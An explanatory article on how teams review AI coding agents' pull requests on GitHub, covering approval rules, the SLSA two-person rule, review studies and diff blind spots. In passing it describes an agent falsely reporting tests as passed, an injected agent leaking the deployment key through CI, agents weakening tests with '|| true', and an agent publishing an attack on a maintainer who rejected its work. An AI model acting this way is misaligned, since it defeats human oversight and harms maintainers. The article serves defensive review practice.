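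Required checks are usually CI tests. By default they must pass on code that includes the latest version of the main branch, which catches conflicts with colleagues' recent work. But a skipped check counts as a pass. Unless the administrator names one app as a check's only valid source, any person or program with write access can also set its result, so an agent with a suitable key could report that the tests passed when they hadn't run. The saved balance would also pass if the tests did run, because none of the shop's tests compares the displayed balance with the ledger.

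With dismissal switched on, GitHub records the diff that Bob approved and cancels his approval if the diff changes. Merging a colleague's related work can also cancel it, so Bob may have to approve again when the agent has written nothing new. After a few repeat approvals, he may start approving without looking. A milder setting requires that someone other than the person who made the most recent push approve it. GitHub presents this setting as a compromise for pull requests with many reviewers, and recommends dismissal to teams worried about someone adding unapproved code to an approved pull request.

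None of these rules applies to administrators by default. GitHub's *Managing a branch protection rule* lists an option, "Do not allow bypassing the above settings", that extends them to everyone. Even then, an administrator can edit or delete the rule. Administrators can also name accounts that may skip pull requests, and a ruleset's bypass list can include GitHub Apps, which are accounts for software. An agent on that list could change the main branch without review. If Alice is an administrator and her agent runs with her credentials, the agent may have her exemption too.

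### GitHub's extra rules for Copilot

Copilot's agent can push to only one branch. GitHub doesn't let it approve or merge pull requests, or change its own pull request from a draft to "Ready for review". GitHub also signs the agent's commits, so a reviewer can confirm that they came from Copilot and that nobody has altered them since.

If a repository requires approvals, the person who asked Copilot for a pull request can't supply one of them. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says another reviewer must approve it. During the 2025 preview, GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot* said the requester couldn't approve the pull request at all. Later GitHub documentation says the requester can approve it but that the approval won't count towards the required number, which has the same effect on the merge. When an automation starts the agent, GitHub attributes the pull request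 to the person who created the automation, who can't approve it either.

The requester rule has two gaps. First, it only affects repositories that require approvals, so Alice can merge Copilot's work herself in any other repository. Second, GitHub describes the rule as applying to the person who asked for the pull request, and mentions no such limit on people who ask for changes later. If Bob comments that Copilot should add a column, his approval apparently still counts, so he could approve a column that nobody else has checked.

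Copilot's CI jobs wait for a person's approval because GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project, whose code could be malicious (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*). Repository administrators have been able to turn off this requirement since March 2026.

The wait guards against code that does harm as soon as CI runs it. A test is a program, so a new test can read any password or key available to the job. The agent can also edit the workflow file, which specifies the commands a job runs. Suppose the stranger's issue text has misled the agent into adding a test that sends the shop's deployment key to an outside server. Without the wait, CI would run the test shortly after the agent pushed it, and Bob could not undo the leak by rejecting the pull request the next morning. GitHub restricts the agent's own internet access,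 but a CI job is separate from the agent's session and may not have the same limits. GitHub warns that switching off the wait could let unreviewed code gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

Nobody can find out whether Copilot's code passes the tests until someone clicks the button. In a repository whose CI jobs have no secrets and can only read the code, an administrator can remove this wait with little added risk. The shop's CI holds deployment keys, so there the risk would outweigh the benefit of faster test results. The protection also depends on how carefully the person inspects the workflow files before clicking. Anyone with write access may click, including Alice, and GitHub has no way to check whether she looked at the files first.

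Claude Tag's pull requests don't have this wait by default. According to Anthropic's *Configure GitHub access*, Claude's pushes start CI jobs as any other author's would. Claude can also edit workflow files, but it can't approve a waiting job. Anthropic explains that approval runs new code with the repository's secrets, "so it needs a person".

### Who can merge Alice's change

In this table, the main branch requires one approval, except where the repository has no protection. Alice and Bob have write access but are not administrators. Dismissal of old approvals is off, which is the default, and any required checks have passed.

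| What happens | Whose approval counts | Who can merge |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot opens the pull request at Alice's request | Bob's | Alice or Bob, once Bob approves |
| An agent on Alice's machine opens it under her name | Bob's, because GitHub treats Alice as the author | Alice or Bob, once Bob approves |
| An agent with its own account opens it, and nothing links it to Alice | Alice's or Bob's | Alice or Bob, once either approves, so Alice can do it alone |
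| The repository has no protection | No approval is necessary | Anyone with write access, immediately |
| Copilot pushes another commit after Bob approves | Bob's earlier approval | Alice or Bob, even if neither has read the new commit |

When the agent opens a pull request from Alice's account, she can't approve it, just as if she had written the code herself. The command-line version of Codex lists the developer as the author of its commits by default, and *Identify Codex CLI Git Commits for an Audit Trail* (Tietze, 2026) shows how to make it list itself instead. This makes the commit history more accurate but doesn't change who may approve the pull request, because that depends on the account that opened it and not on the commit's author field, which anyone can edit.

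An agent that can use Alice's login can also approve other people's pull requests as Alice. Charlie Labs, which sells a coding agent, warns in *Repo safety* that GitHub can't distinguish an agent using a person's account from that person. If Bob asked Copilot for a change and the agent on Alice's machine approved it, GitHub would record the approval as Alice's and let Bob merge, even though he was the only person involved in a process that seems to require two.

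Without branch protection, an agent with write access can merge its own pull request or push straight to the main branch. GitHub prevents Copilot's agent from doing either in any repository.

The late commit is easy to overlook because the page still shows that Bob approved. If Alice asks Copilot to tidy up the code after his review and Copilot also changes how refunds work, his approval still applies to the pull request, including the refund change. If dismissal is switched on, neither Alice nor Copilot can merge until Bob approves the new version.

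### Agents with accounts of their own

A developer can approve their own agent's work if the agent opens pull requests from a separate account and GitHub has no rule connecting that account to the developer. According to their current documentation, Devin and Claude Tag work this way in at least some settings.

According to Devin's GitHub guide, administrators can choose whose name appears on a pull request. If all pull requests are opened as Devin, the guide describes nothing that would stop Alice from approving them. The "User" setting opens the pull request as Alice if she has linked her GitHub account and as Devin if she hasn't, so she could still approve her own requests by not linking her account. The "User only" setting closes most of that gap by blocking pull requests for anyone without a linked account, although automations still use Devin's account.

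Devin can also open a pull request as someone who contributed to the session, if an administrator allows it. Say Alice starts a session, Bob adds one remark, and Devin opens the pull request as Bob. GitHub would then refuse Bob's approval but accept Alice's, even though she requested the work.

Devin's *SDLC integration* states that Devin is subject to the same branch protections as a human engineer. That is accurate, but the protections only compare accounts, and Alice's account isn't Devin's, so they don't help here.

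According to Anthropic, the Claude GitHub App is the author of Claude Tag's pull requests even when the request came from a direct message, so Alice's approval would count. An earlier version of Anthropic's page listed the person who asked as the author of a pull request from a direct message, so her approval wouldn't have counted then. This product change altered who could approve, and a team could have missed it because its own branch protection settings stayed the same.

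Claude may also be able to approve or merge pull requests itself. Anthropic's *Work with GitHub* advises users who don't want this to set up branch protection that restricts who can merge. It also suggests telling Claude "I do the approving and merging", but warns that this is "an instruction Claude can lose track of, not a control".

OpenAI's *Codex web* tells users to connect their GitHub account so that Codex can create pull requests, but OpenAI doesn't appear to document whose name goes on them. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Does OpenAI Codex add any default commit-level metadata in Git workflows?*, a user reports finding no sign of Codex in its commits, though Devin's and Copilot's could be identified from the author details. Alice can approve a Codex pull request if Codex opens it from its own account, but not if it uses her connected account. A team can find out which account Codex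 uses by checking the author of one of its own Codex pull requests.

Charlie Labs recommends requiring approval from a team that contains only people, and giving agents no administrator or bypass rights. This keeps another agent's account from approving the change, but the person who asked the agent for the change would normally belong to that team and could still approve it.

### The two-person rule in SLSA

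SLSA (2025), short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a specification for protecting software against tampering that includes a similar control. Version 1.2 added requirements for how organisations write and review source code. SLSA's *Source* sets out four levels. The first requires version control, the second a reliable history, and the third technical rules that the platform enforces continuously. The fourth requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change to a protected branch before it goes in.

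SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. A change needs two different trusted persons, either an uploader and a reviewer or two reviewers. An agent can't be a trusted person, so if it counts as the uploader, two trusted persons have to review its work.

| How the pull request arrives | Who has to agree under GitHub's one-approval rule | Does it meet SLSA's two-person rule? |
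|---|---|---|
| Under Alice's name | Alice as author, Bob as reviewer | On paper, even if Alice hasn't read the code |
| From Copilot, at Alice's request | Bob | Only if Alice's request counts as agreeing to the code |
| From an agent with its own account | Alice or Bob | No |

In the Copilot case, Alice asked for a faster page and may never have seen the line that reads a saved balance. SLSA requires agreement to the change, and it seems a stretch to say she gave it.

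Raising the number of required approvals to two fixes the last case, because Alice and Bob would both have to approve. But the requirement applies to every pull request into the branch. Alice's approval doesn't count on a pull request from Copilot or under her own name, so two other people would have to approve it. If Alice and Bob are the whole team, they couldn't merge those changes unless an administrator bypassed the rule.

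SLSA lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot" from the two-person rule. Its example is Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating outside software packages. The organisation must authorise the robot for explicitly defined contexts, and no single person may be able to influence its identity or codebase. Exempting a coding agent would allow the one-person changes that the rule is meant to prevent, because a developer can make the agent write almost anything with a single message. A company could still argue that the agent qualifies, since that developer can't rewrite the agent's own program.

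SLSA is stricter than GitHub's defaults in other ways. The approval must apply to the final version, so a team would need to switch on dismissal of stale approvals or another rule with the same effect. Any change merged while a control is switched off breaks the record of continuous enforcement, which has to start again from a later version. SLSA also requires the platform to show reviewers clearly what will change, but, like GitHub, it doesn't check that they look. It says reviews "should" cover security but doesn't require it.

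### Separating requester and approver

The principle behind these rules is older than coding agents. GitHub's *Generative AI-enabled compliance for software development* (2023) describes code review as a way to separate duties, so that no person, account or process can move code to the next stage alone. When people wrote the code themselves, stopping the author from approving it was usually enough, because the author had worked through every line and the reviewer was a second person.

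When an agent writes the code, Alice can request a change without reading any of the code. If she is also the only approver, at most one person reads the change, and she may share the assumption that caused the mistake. She asked for speed, so she is likely to check whether the page is faster. Bob didn't write the request and has more reason to ask where the balance comes from.

A simple calculation shows how much a second reader can matter. Let *w* be the chance that a person notices a given problem while writing the code and *r* the chance that a reviewer notices it. If the two are independent, the problem gets through with probability

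(1 − *w*)(1 − *r*)

With *w* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.6, the problem gets through 20% of the time. If an agent writes the code without noticing the problem and Alice reviews it alone with the same *r*, the problem gets through 40% of the time. Her review is as good as before, but there is no longer a person looking at each line while writing it. An agent that checks its own work would do better, but probably not with the saved balance, which passes the tests.

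Separation also protects against a dishonest employee or a stolen password. An attacker who takes over Alice's account can't approve a pull request that the account opened. But if the shop uses an agent with its own account, the attacker can have the agent write the code and then approve it as Alice, so one stolen password is enough to change what customers use.

The main objection to the requester rule is that Alice may be the best reviewer available. She knows the payments page, and Bob may approve in twenty seconds to get back to his own work. If Bob would notice the problem only 10% of the time and Alice 60%, replacing her review with his raises the chance of a miss from 40% to 90%. If both read the diff, the chance is 36%. The rule helps only if Alice still reads the diff when her approval doesn't count, and the platform doesn't require her to.

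## How people review agent-written pull requests in practice

GitHub records who approved a pull request, who commented on it and who pushed commits, but not who read the diff. Researchers therefore have to use records like these to infer how carefully people review agents' code.

Much of the public evidence comes from AIDev, a dataset of agent-written pull requests on GitHub released in 2025. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues read a sample from it by hand (*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, 2026). Raida and Hou (*Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, 2026) and Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, 2026) sorted much larger samples automatically. Watanabe, Li and colleagues collected their own sample of pull requests labelled as Claude Code's work and compared them with others that the same developers opened without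 the label (*On the Use of Agentic Coding*, 2025).

| Study | Agent-written pull requests | Projects | Trace of human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and colleagues | 567, from February to April 2025 | 157, with at least 10 stars | Commits after the first one |
| Raida and Hou | 25,264, from May to July 2025 | 2,361, with at least 100 stars | Names on reviews, comments, commits and merges |
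| Duma and colleagues | 33,596, from AIDev | At least 100 stars | Recorded reviews |
| Peralta and colleagues | 717, sampled from 9,799 in AIDev | At least 500 stars | Feedback followed by a revision, or a reviewer's own commit |

Stars are a rough measure of a project's popularity. All four studies cover public projects and agents from 2025, so their results may not apply to a company's private code or newer agents.

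### What silence can mean

Peralta and colleagues inspected 364 merged pull requests. In 79.1% of them, they found no sign that a reviewer's comment led to a revision, and no commit by a reviewer. The agent revised its code after feedback in 7.7%, and a reviewer changed the code directly in another 7.7%. The remaining 5.5% were unclear.

It would be easy to conclude that nobody reviewed four out of five. But a reviewer who reads a good change carefully has no reason to ask for a revision. Let *r* be the share of pull requests that someone reads carefully, and *c* the chance that a careful reader finds something to change. If only careful readers ask for changes, the share with a visible intervention is

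*r* × *c* = 0.154

Reviewers found something to change in 15% of these pull requests. They may have read all of them carefully, or they may have read only about 31% carefully, if a careful reader would have changed half of them. The data fit both possibilities equally well.

The result also depends on which agents are in the sample. Codex wrote 167 of the 364 merged pull requests, and 165 of those showed no intervention. Without Codex, the share with no intervention falls from 79% to 62%. Reviewers gave feedback or added commits in 29 of Copilot's 49 pull requests. Peralta and colleagues think the difference between agents partly reflects the habits of the projects that use them. Another likely reason is that Copilot can open its pull request early and receive corrections there. If a developer corrects an agent in a private session before opening the pull request, the pull request doesn't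 show those corrections.

It is unclear how many of the silent merges received any human attention. Peralta and colleagues say they first removed pull requests without human comments, which reduced their dataset by only 11%. Yet the counts in Duma and colleagues' study imply that a person reviewed 16% of agent-written pull requests in the same source. The gap may arise partly because more popular projects review more, but the two studies probably also counted different things, since a comment in the general discussion isn't a recorded review.

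In projects where Duma and colleagues could compare the two, people had reviewed 30% of agent-written pull requests and 31% of human-written ones, so the 16% figure doesn't show that people neglect agents' code in particular. Pull requests often went without comments before agents arrived. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Khelifi and colleagues in which the median pull request had no comment on any line of code, whether a person or an agent had written it. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found review comments on 1,501 of 6,819 accepted agent-written pull requests (22%).

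A comment doesn't prove careful reading either. Duma and colleagues counted "lgtm" (looks good to me) and "thanks" as human review. 28% of people's comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test. A developer can make that request after seeing a red mark next to the test, without opening the diff.

### One developer, usually the one who asked

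Raida and Hou found that in 78.9% of the pull requests they sampled, one developer both reviewed the code and committed to it, though the count they give, 19,488, is 77.1% of the full sample. In another 9.8%, one person reviewed and only the agent committed code. Two or more people took part in the remaining 11.3%.

Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* describes the typical case as a developer who reads the agent's code, fixes what needs fixing and merges it. Raida and Hou's classification can't establish this, because it treated a commit as the agent's only if its author details or message contained a word such as "codex" or "copilot". Codex's command-line version lists the developer as the author by default, so some of the apparent human fixes are probably the agent's own work. Peralta and colleagues read the pull requests and found reviewers' commits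 in only 7.7% of merged ones. The two studies define their categories differently, but the gap is too large for Raida and Hou's 78.9% to be a good estimate of how often people repair agents' code.

There is stronger evidence that one person usually handles an agent's pull request. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40.1% of agent-written pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. In such a case, Alice asks for the faster page, looks over the result and merges it without Bob ever seeing it.

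Many of these developers may have had nobody else to ask for a review. Raida and Hou found that projects with one to five contributors averaged about 50 agent-written pull requests each in three months, while larger projects averaged six or seven. The median project in every size group had one or two, so a few active small projects account for much of the sample. Raida told Help Net Security that even small projects with more than 30 agent-written pull requests mostly kept to a single reviewer.

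She also said that projects merged 81.2% of the pull requests handled by one person and 80.3% of those handled by several. A second reader may still help, because single reviewers mostly handled new features while groups mostly handled fixes. The rates also don't show whether merging was the right decision, and the dataset has no information on later reverts or repairs.

These habits seem to have changed quickly. Agarwal and colleagues report that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. Studies of mid-2025 data may therefore describe an unusually careless period. But Yu and colleagues found that individual reviewers comment less and approve more as they get used to agents. Both trends could be real if more pull requests now get a review but the average review is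 less thorough.

Agarwal and colleagues warn that a defensible change of method can reverse such results. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if the developer who invoked the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author.

### Why people reject agents' work

A rejected pull request is clearer evidence of review than one merged without comment, but the reason for the rejection is often missing. Of the 353 rejections that Peralta and colleagues read, 35.7% were clear agent failures, such as code that failed its tests or that a reviewer said didn't work. Another 31.2% had other causes, including duplicated work, inactivity and pull requests opened only as tests. The remaining 33.1% had no visible explanation. The share of agent failures could therefore be from 36% to 69%, depending on how many of the unexplained rejections were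 also failures.

Watanabe and colleagues found even less explanation for rejections. Projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests, compared with 91.0% of the human-written ones. They closed 59 of the 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests without comment. The most common reason given was that the project had solved the problem another way. Only four rejections clearly resulted from technical faults in the code.

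Once accepted, Claude Code and human-written pull requests looked much alike. Developers merged 54.9% of the accepted Claude Code pull requests and 58.5% of the accepted human-written ones without any commit after the first. Almost half of the pull requests that needed revision got a bug fix. The median time to merge was a little over an hour for both groups.

That comparison is better than most because it matches authors and projects. However, the researchers could identify Claude Code's work only by the label in the description, so if developers deleted the label, some agent-written code may have ended up in the human group. The researchers also dropped 176 labelled pull requests because they had no match. Developers chose which tasks to give Claude Code, so the lower acceptance rate may partly reflect the tasks.

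### A company that doubled its output

Open-source projects can ignore a pull request for months, but a company's engineers have targets to meet. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

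The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times as many. AI tools probably didn't cause the whole increase. He et al. compared developers at the same company in the same month and estimated that AI use had multiplied output by about 1.46. That estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The company also didn't limit spending on the tools, so other companies may see smaller gains.

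The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%. IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy* reported the same fall, crediting researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, but it describes the same study, so it isn't separate evidence of a wider trend.

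Percentages hide how much the unreviewed code grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had about 310 by April 2026. Applying the approximate shares that He and colleagues report gives these numbers:

| What people did | Early 2025, per 100 pull requests | April 2026, per 310 pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
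| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, though the share they commented on nearly halved. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Automated reviewers checked many of these, and late in the period the company began approving some changes automatically.

Reviewers seem to have given agents' code at least as much attention as other code. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those the company labelled as AI-written were as likely as the others to get a human review. They also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge and received about 9% more comments. Reviewers may have found them harder to judge, or the work itself may have been harder in ways that diff size doesn't measure.

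Agent-written and human-written pull requests went through about the same number of review rounds. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a contrasting study by Zhong and colleagues, who analysed 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code. The extra effort of reviewing an agent's work therefore seems to vary between settings, and counting rounds doesn't measure the time reviewers spend reading.

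### What flat revert rates show

Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of the company's pull requests, and their share didn't rise among developers who adopted AI tools. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because the share should have grown if thinner review had let through many faults that people quickly noticed and had to undo.

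Revert data are much weaker evidence about a fault like the saved balance. Before anyone can revert that line, a customer has to notice an old balance and complain, and somebody has to trace the complaint to the right change. A developer may then fix the line in a new pull request, which doesn't count as a revert. The company's data also don't include outages or customer reports, and they end too soon to show whether the code has become harder to maintain.

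A flat revert rate can still mean more reverts in total. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4 times, while pull requests of all kinds rose 1.8 times and bug fixes rose 2.6 times. The extra fixes may have cleared a backlog of old faults or repaired new ones, but the researchers couldn't determine which without an issue tracker.

They checked which pull requests authors opened in the week after an AI-labelled change. Fixes and new features were each about five percentage points more likely than after other changes, which suggests that these authors were busier in general, not just with repairs. But the check counted only pull requests by the same author in the same repository, so it would have missed repairs made by anyone else.

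The lost human reviews may have been useful even though reverts stayed flat. Automated review expanded over the same months and newer models came out, and either change could have offset the loss of human scrutiny.

### How many hours review needs

Suppose a team has 12 hours a day to review pull requests. If it gets 20 a day and spends 30 minutes on each, reviewing takes 10 hours. If the volume grows 2.09 times, about 42 would arrive each day, and reviewing them would take 21 hours.

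The team could give every pull request about 17 minutes. It could also keep to 30 minutes, review 24 a day and let the other 18 wait, in which case 90 would be waiting after a five-day week. Or it could merge those 18 unread. In general, *V* pull requests a day at *t* hours each fit into *H* hours of reviewing only if

*V* × *t* ≤ *H*

This estimate may be too optimistic because it assumes that the new pull requests are no harder to review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. If review time grew in proportion, each pull request would take 52 minutes to review, and the team would need 36 hours of review time a day. Some of the extra lines are probably routine and quick to read, so the real figure should be lower.

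The team could also spend more hours reviewing, since agents save time on writing code. The nine extra hours a day come to less than an hour each for a team of ten. The shortage of review time is therefore partly a choice, but the company's target discouraged people from reviewing more. It counted merged pull requests, so an hour that Bob spent reviewing Alice's code improved her figures but not his. He et al. recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes may skip human review.

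### Predicting which pull requests need attention

Teams that can't review every change thoroughly would like to know which ones need the most time. Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, tested whether software could predict this from information available when a pull request opens, such as its title, description, size and project.

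Their best model for predicting merges had an F1 score of 0.958. F1 combines precision (how many of the predicted merges happened) with recall (how many of the actual merges the model predicted), and a perfect score is 1. However, always guessing "merged" does almost as well. Since projects merged 91.8% of the pull requests, that guess has a precision of 0.918 and a recall of 1, so its score is

2 × 0.918 × 1 / (0.918 + 1) = 0.957

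A fairer test is to give the model one merged and one rejected pull request and check which it rates as more likely to merge. It rates the merged one higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Review effort was harder to predict. The models explained 20% of the variation in the number of comments and 12% in time to merge. Their predictions of time to merge were off by 24 hours on average. Diff size helped somewhat, but waiting times also depend on who is available and what else they have to do.

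The strongest predictors of a merge included the lengths of the description and title. These are poor guides to an agent's work, because an agent can write a long description with almost no effort. In Watanabe and colleagues' sample, the median description was 355 words for Claude Code and 56 for people. A model trained on past merges learns what reviewers accepted, including anything they approved without reading. It would probably rate a pull request for Alice's page as safe if the request had a clear title, a thorough description and good timing results.

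### Projects that restrict agent contributions

Volunteer maintainers have less control over their workload than companies do, because anyone can send them a pull request. Some have responded by limiting what they accept. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) examined 44 documents that took a position on the future of pull requests. Twelve proposed restricting who may submit them, 11 proposed replacing them with another unit of work, and only one proposed giving up human review altogether.

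The Rust programming language project accepts code generated by language models only if the contributor discloses it and the change is "Pre-arranged, noncritical, high-quality, well-tested, and well-reviewed". Reviewers may close a pull request that breaks these rules "no questions asked". LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, asks contributors to label model-generated code, partly to help reviewers. It also bans "agents that take action in our digital spaces without human approval".

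Requiring contributors to arrange a change beforehand reduces the number of pull requests, and closing one without discussion takes seconds instead of half an hour. Limiting agents to noncritical code reduces the harm if a tired reviewer misses something. But maintainers who follow these rules will turn away some good changes.

Enforcing these policies depends heavily on contributors' honesty. A maintainer can't reliably tell from a diff whether a model wrote it, so a contributor who hides this may get a full review instead of the quick refusal that disclosure would bring. The policies still give maintainers a reason to refuse a pull request without finding a fault in the code.

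### Pressure on the person who says no

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, closed an OpenClaw agent's pull request for a small performance improvement because the project had reserved the task for human contributors. The code stayed out of matplotlib, but the agent then published a blog post that attacked Shambaugh's character by name and accused him of gatekeeping.

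It is unclear how much the person running the agent had encouraged this behaviour, but it made little difference to the maintainer because the post was public either way. An agent can write such a post in minutes, while a volunteer may spend days answering it. Maintainers who expect that might accept a doubtful change to avoid a quarrel, or stop reviewing agents' work altogether. The studies of merged and rejected pull requests would not show either reaction.

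In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported a test of more deliberate pressure, in which fake identities pressed a maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer rejected it. That is encouraging, but one refusal isn't enough to estimate how often maintainers would resist such pressure, particularly if it lasted for months.

If a project requires approval from someone with write access, fake supporters have to persuade such a person to merge a change or gain write access themselves. Attackers gained that access to xz Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. Accounts that were probably fake complained about slow progress until the overstretched volunteer maintainer gave a helpful newcomer more control. The newcomer later added a backdoor, which was discovered in 2024. Agents make it easier to run both the helpful account and the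 complaining ones, and a maintainer with too many pull requests to review has more reason to welcome help.

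## What a reviewer can and cannot detect in a diff

Even a reviewer who has plenty of time and is under no pressure to approve a pull request can catch only the faults they can see in the diff or infer from it. A diff shows the changed lines and usually only a few unchanged lines around them. It leaves out the rest of the program and anything the agent did outside the repository.

Reviewers often need more than the diff to recognise a bug. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) traced each of 1,800 bugs, all found and confirmed by people, to the pull request that introduced it. The bug was visible in the diff itself in 46.1% of cases in popular open-source projects, but in only 22.8% of cases in two large repositories at one company. To recognise the others, a reviewer had to know the project, check other files or run the code. These shares are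 approximate, because a language model sorted the bugs and its labels didn't always match people's.

### A permission check that some requests skip

Alice's pull request contains dozens of edits besides the saved balance. Suppose one of them speeds up the list of a customer's past payments:

```
  def payment_history(viewer, customer):
+     saved = cache.get_history(customer)
+     if saved:
+         return saved
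      check_may_view(viewer, customer)
-     return ledger.history(customer)
+     history = ledger.history(customer)
+     cache.save_history(customer, history)
+     return history
```

The line with `check_may_view` blocks anyone who isn't allowed to see this customer's payments. The old version ran this check on every request. The new version first looks for a saved copy and, if there is one, returns it without running the check. Once a customer has opened her payment history, a stranger who requests the same page may receive the saved copy.

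All the tests pass. One creates a new customer and confirms that a stranger can't open her history. There is no saved copy of a new customer's history, so the function reaches the check and refuses the stranger. Another confirms that the customer can see her own payments. Neither test requests the same history twice.

The fault is easy to miss because the diff leaves the permission check in place, as an unchanged line in the middle of the edit. To notice the problem, Bob has to follow a second request through the function and see that the function returns before reaching the check. Then he has to find out whether the calling code checks permission first. If the payments page does, customers are safe there, but a receipts page might rely on the function's check. A test that opens the history as the customer and then as a stranger would settle the question in seconds, if Bob thought of writing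 one.

| What Bob wants to know | What he gets from the diff | Where he could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Which other pages use this function? | Only uses on or near the changed lines | A search of the repository |
| What happens when thousands of customers visit at once? | The code, but no measurements | A test under heavy load |
| Why did the old code include a line that the agent removed? | Only that the line is gone | The project's history, or the colleague who wrote it |
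| Is the description true? | Evidence for some of its claims | Running the code and repeating the agent's measurements |

The reason a removed line was originally added can be the hardest of these to recover. If the agent deletes a half-second pause, the page gets faster, but a colleague may have added the pause because the bank's system rejects rapid requests. Bob can find that out from the project's history only if the colleague wrote it down.

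An inaccurate description can also mislead a reviewer. Yang and colleagues found cases where AI reviewers trusted a false description or code comment. Bob could make the same mistake if the agent's description claims that payment history now loads five times faster "with no change in behaviour".

The speed claim is also hard to confirm by reading the diff. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 performance fixes that agents had proposed to public repositories, and re-ran 30 merged ones that had changed a test. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three fell short of it, and nine showed no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that no test covered. Such changes aren't always harmful, but they would include the skipped permission check.

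In one pull request in the study, Devin reported cutting a calculation from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. One maintainer suggested a stricter limit for the new timing test, a second approved the change, and the first merged it 1.1 hours after the pull request was opened. Nobody reported repeating the measurement. These maintainers had more evidence than most, since only 11% of the fixes came with a performance test or benchmark.

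### GitHub's warning signs

GitHub's May 2026 guide lists five warning signs in agent-written pull requests: weakened tests, duplicated code, plausible but wrong logic, agents that stop responding to review, and untrusted text in automated workflows, which is a prompt injection risk.

An agent whose tests fail can delete them, skip them, or add `|| true` to the test command, which makes a failure count as a success. GitHub advises reviewers to look at test settings and CI files before application code, and to block a change that weakens them unless the author can justify it. Weakened tests are probably the easiest warning sign to spot, because a deleted test appears in the diff as removed lines.

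Duplicated code is harder to recognise because the diff doesn't show the original. If the agent writes its own version of `check_may_view` and the shop later tightens the original, the copy will still apply the old rule. GitHub recommends searching the repository for an equivalent of every new helper function, and warns that agents will copy any duplicate that reviewers let through.

The guide supports this advice with a January 2026 study, *More Code, Less Reuse*, which found that agents' code was more redundant and that reviewers felt better about approving it. This appears to be the study by Huang and colleagues that *Reviewing Beyond the Change* describes. That study covered a single Python repository, so the problem may be smaller in other projects.

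Reviewers sometimes direct agents to existing code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* found that 6.5% of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests named something in the repository outside the change. The true share is probably higher, because the automatic count missed many references. Such comments were more common in larger repositories, and people's pull requests showed a similar pattern. The figures don't measure how often a reviewer should have pointed to existing code but didn't.

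GitHub uses the term "hallucinated correctness" for code that passes every test but is wrong. One of its examples is a missing permission check on a branch that no test reaches, as in the payment history. It advises reviewers to trace the most important path from input to output, and to require a new test that fails on the old code. That requirement is useful for a bug fix, because the old code has the bug. It wouldn't expose the skipped check, because the old code was right, so Bob needs a test that passes on the old code and fails on the new code.

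An agent that ignores or keeps misunderstanding feedback mostly wastes reviewers' time. GitHub suggests asking for a plan or a smaller pull request before reading a large one in depth.

The guide also sets out a ten-minute review, with three minutes for tracing one critical path. That may be all a reviewer with a long queue has time for. In Alice's pull request, Bob could sensibly choose to trace the balance, find that it may be out of date, and never look at the payment history. GitHub gives no figures for how many faults this routine catches.

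### Tests that the agent wrote

If the agent's function doesn't account for the second request, the tests it writes probably won't either. A test based on the same mistaken assumption as the code will pass.

Suppose 5% of changes contain a serious fault, sound changes always pass, and the tests catch a share *d* of the faults. After a pass, the chance that a change is faulty is

P(fault | pass) = 0.05(1 − *d*) / (1 − 0.05*d*)

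The pull-request page shows the same green tick whether colleagues or the agent wrote the tests, but a pass is weaker evidence when the tests catch fewer faults. If a change has a 5% chance of containing a fault, passing colleagues' tests that catch 60% of the agent's faults lowers that chance to 2.1%, while passing the agent's own tests that catch only 10% lowers it to 4.5%.

Bob should therefore check which of the passing tests existed before the session and whether the agent changed them. The older tests don't cover everything, but their authors couldn't have fitted them to this change. In a review of coding benchmarks, OpenAI points out that even tests in human-written pull requests can be a poor general standard, because people write them to validate one specific change.

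### Patches that pass tests but fail review

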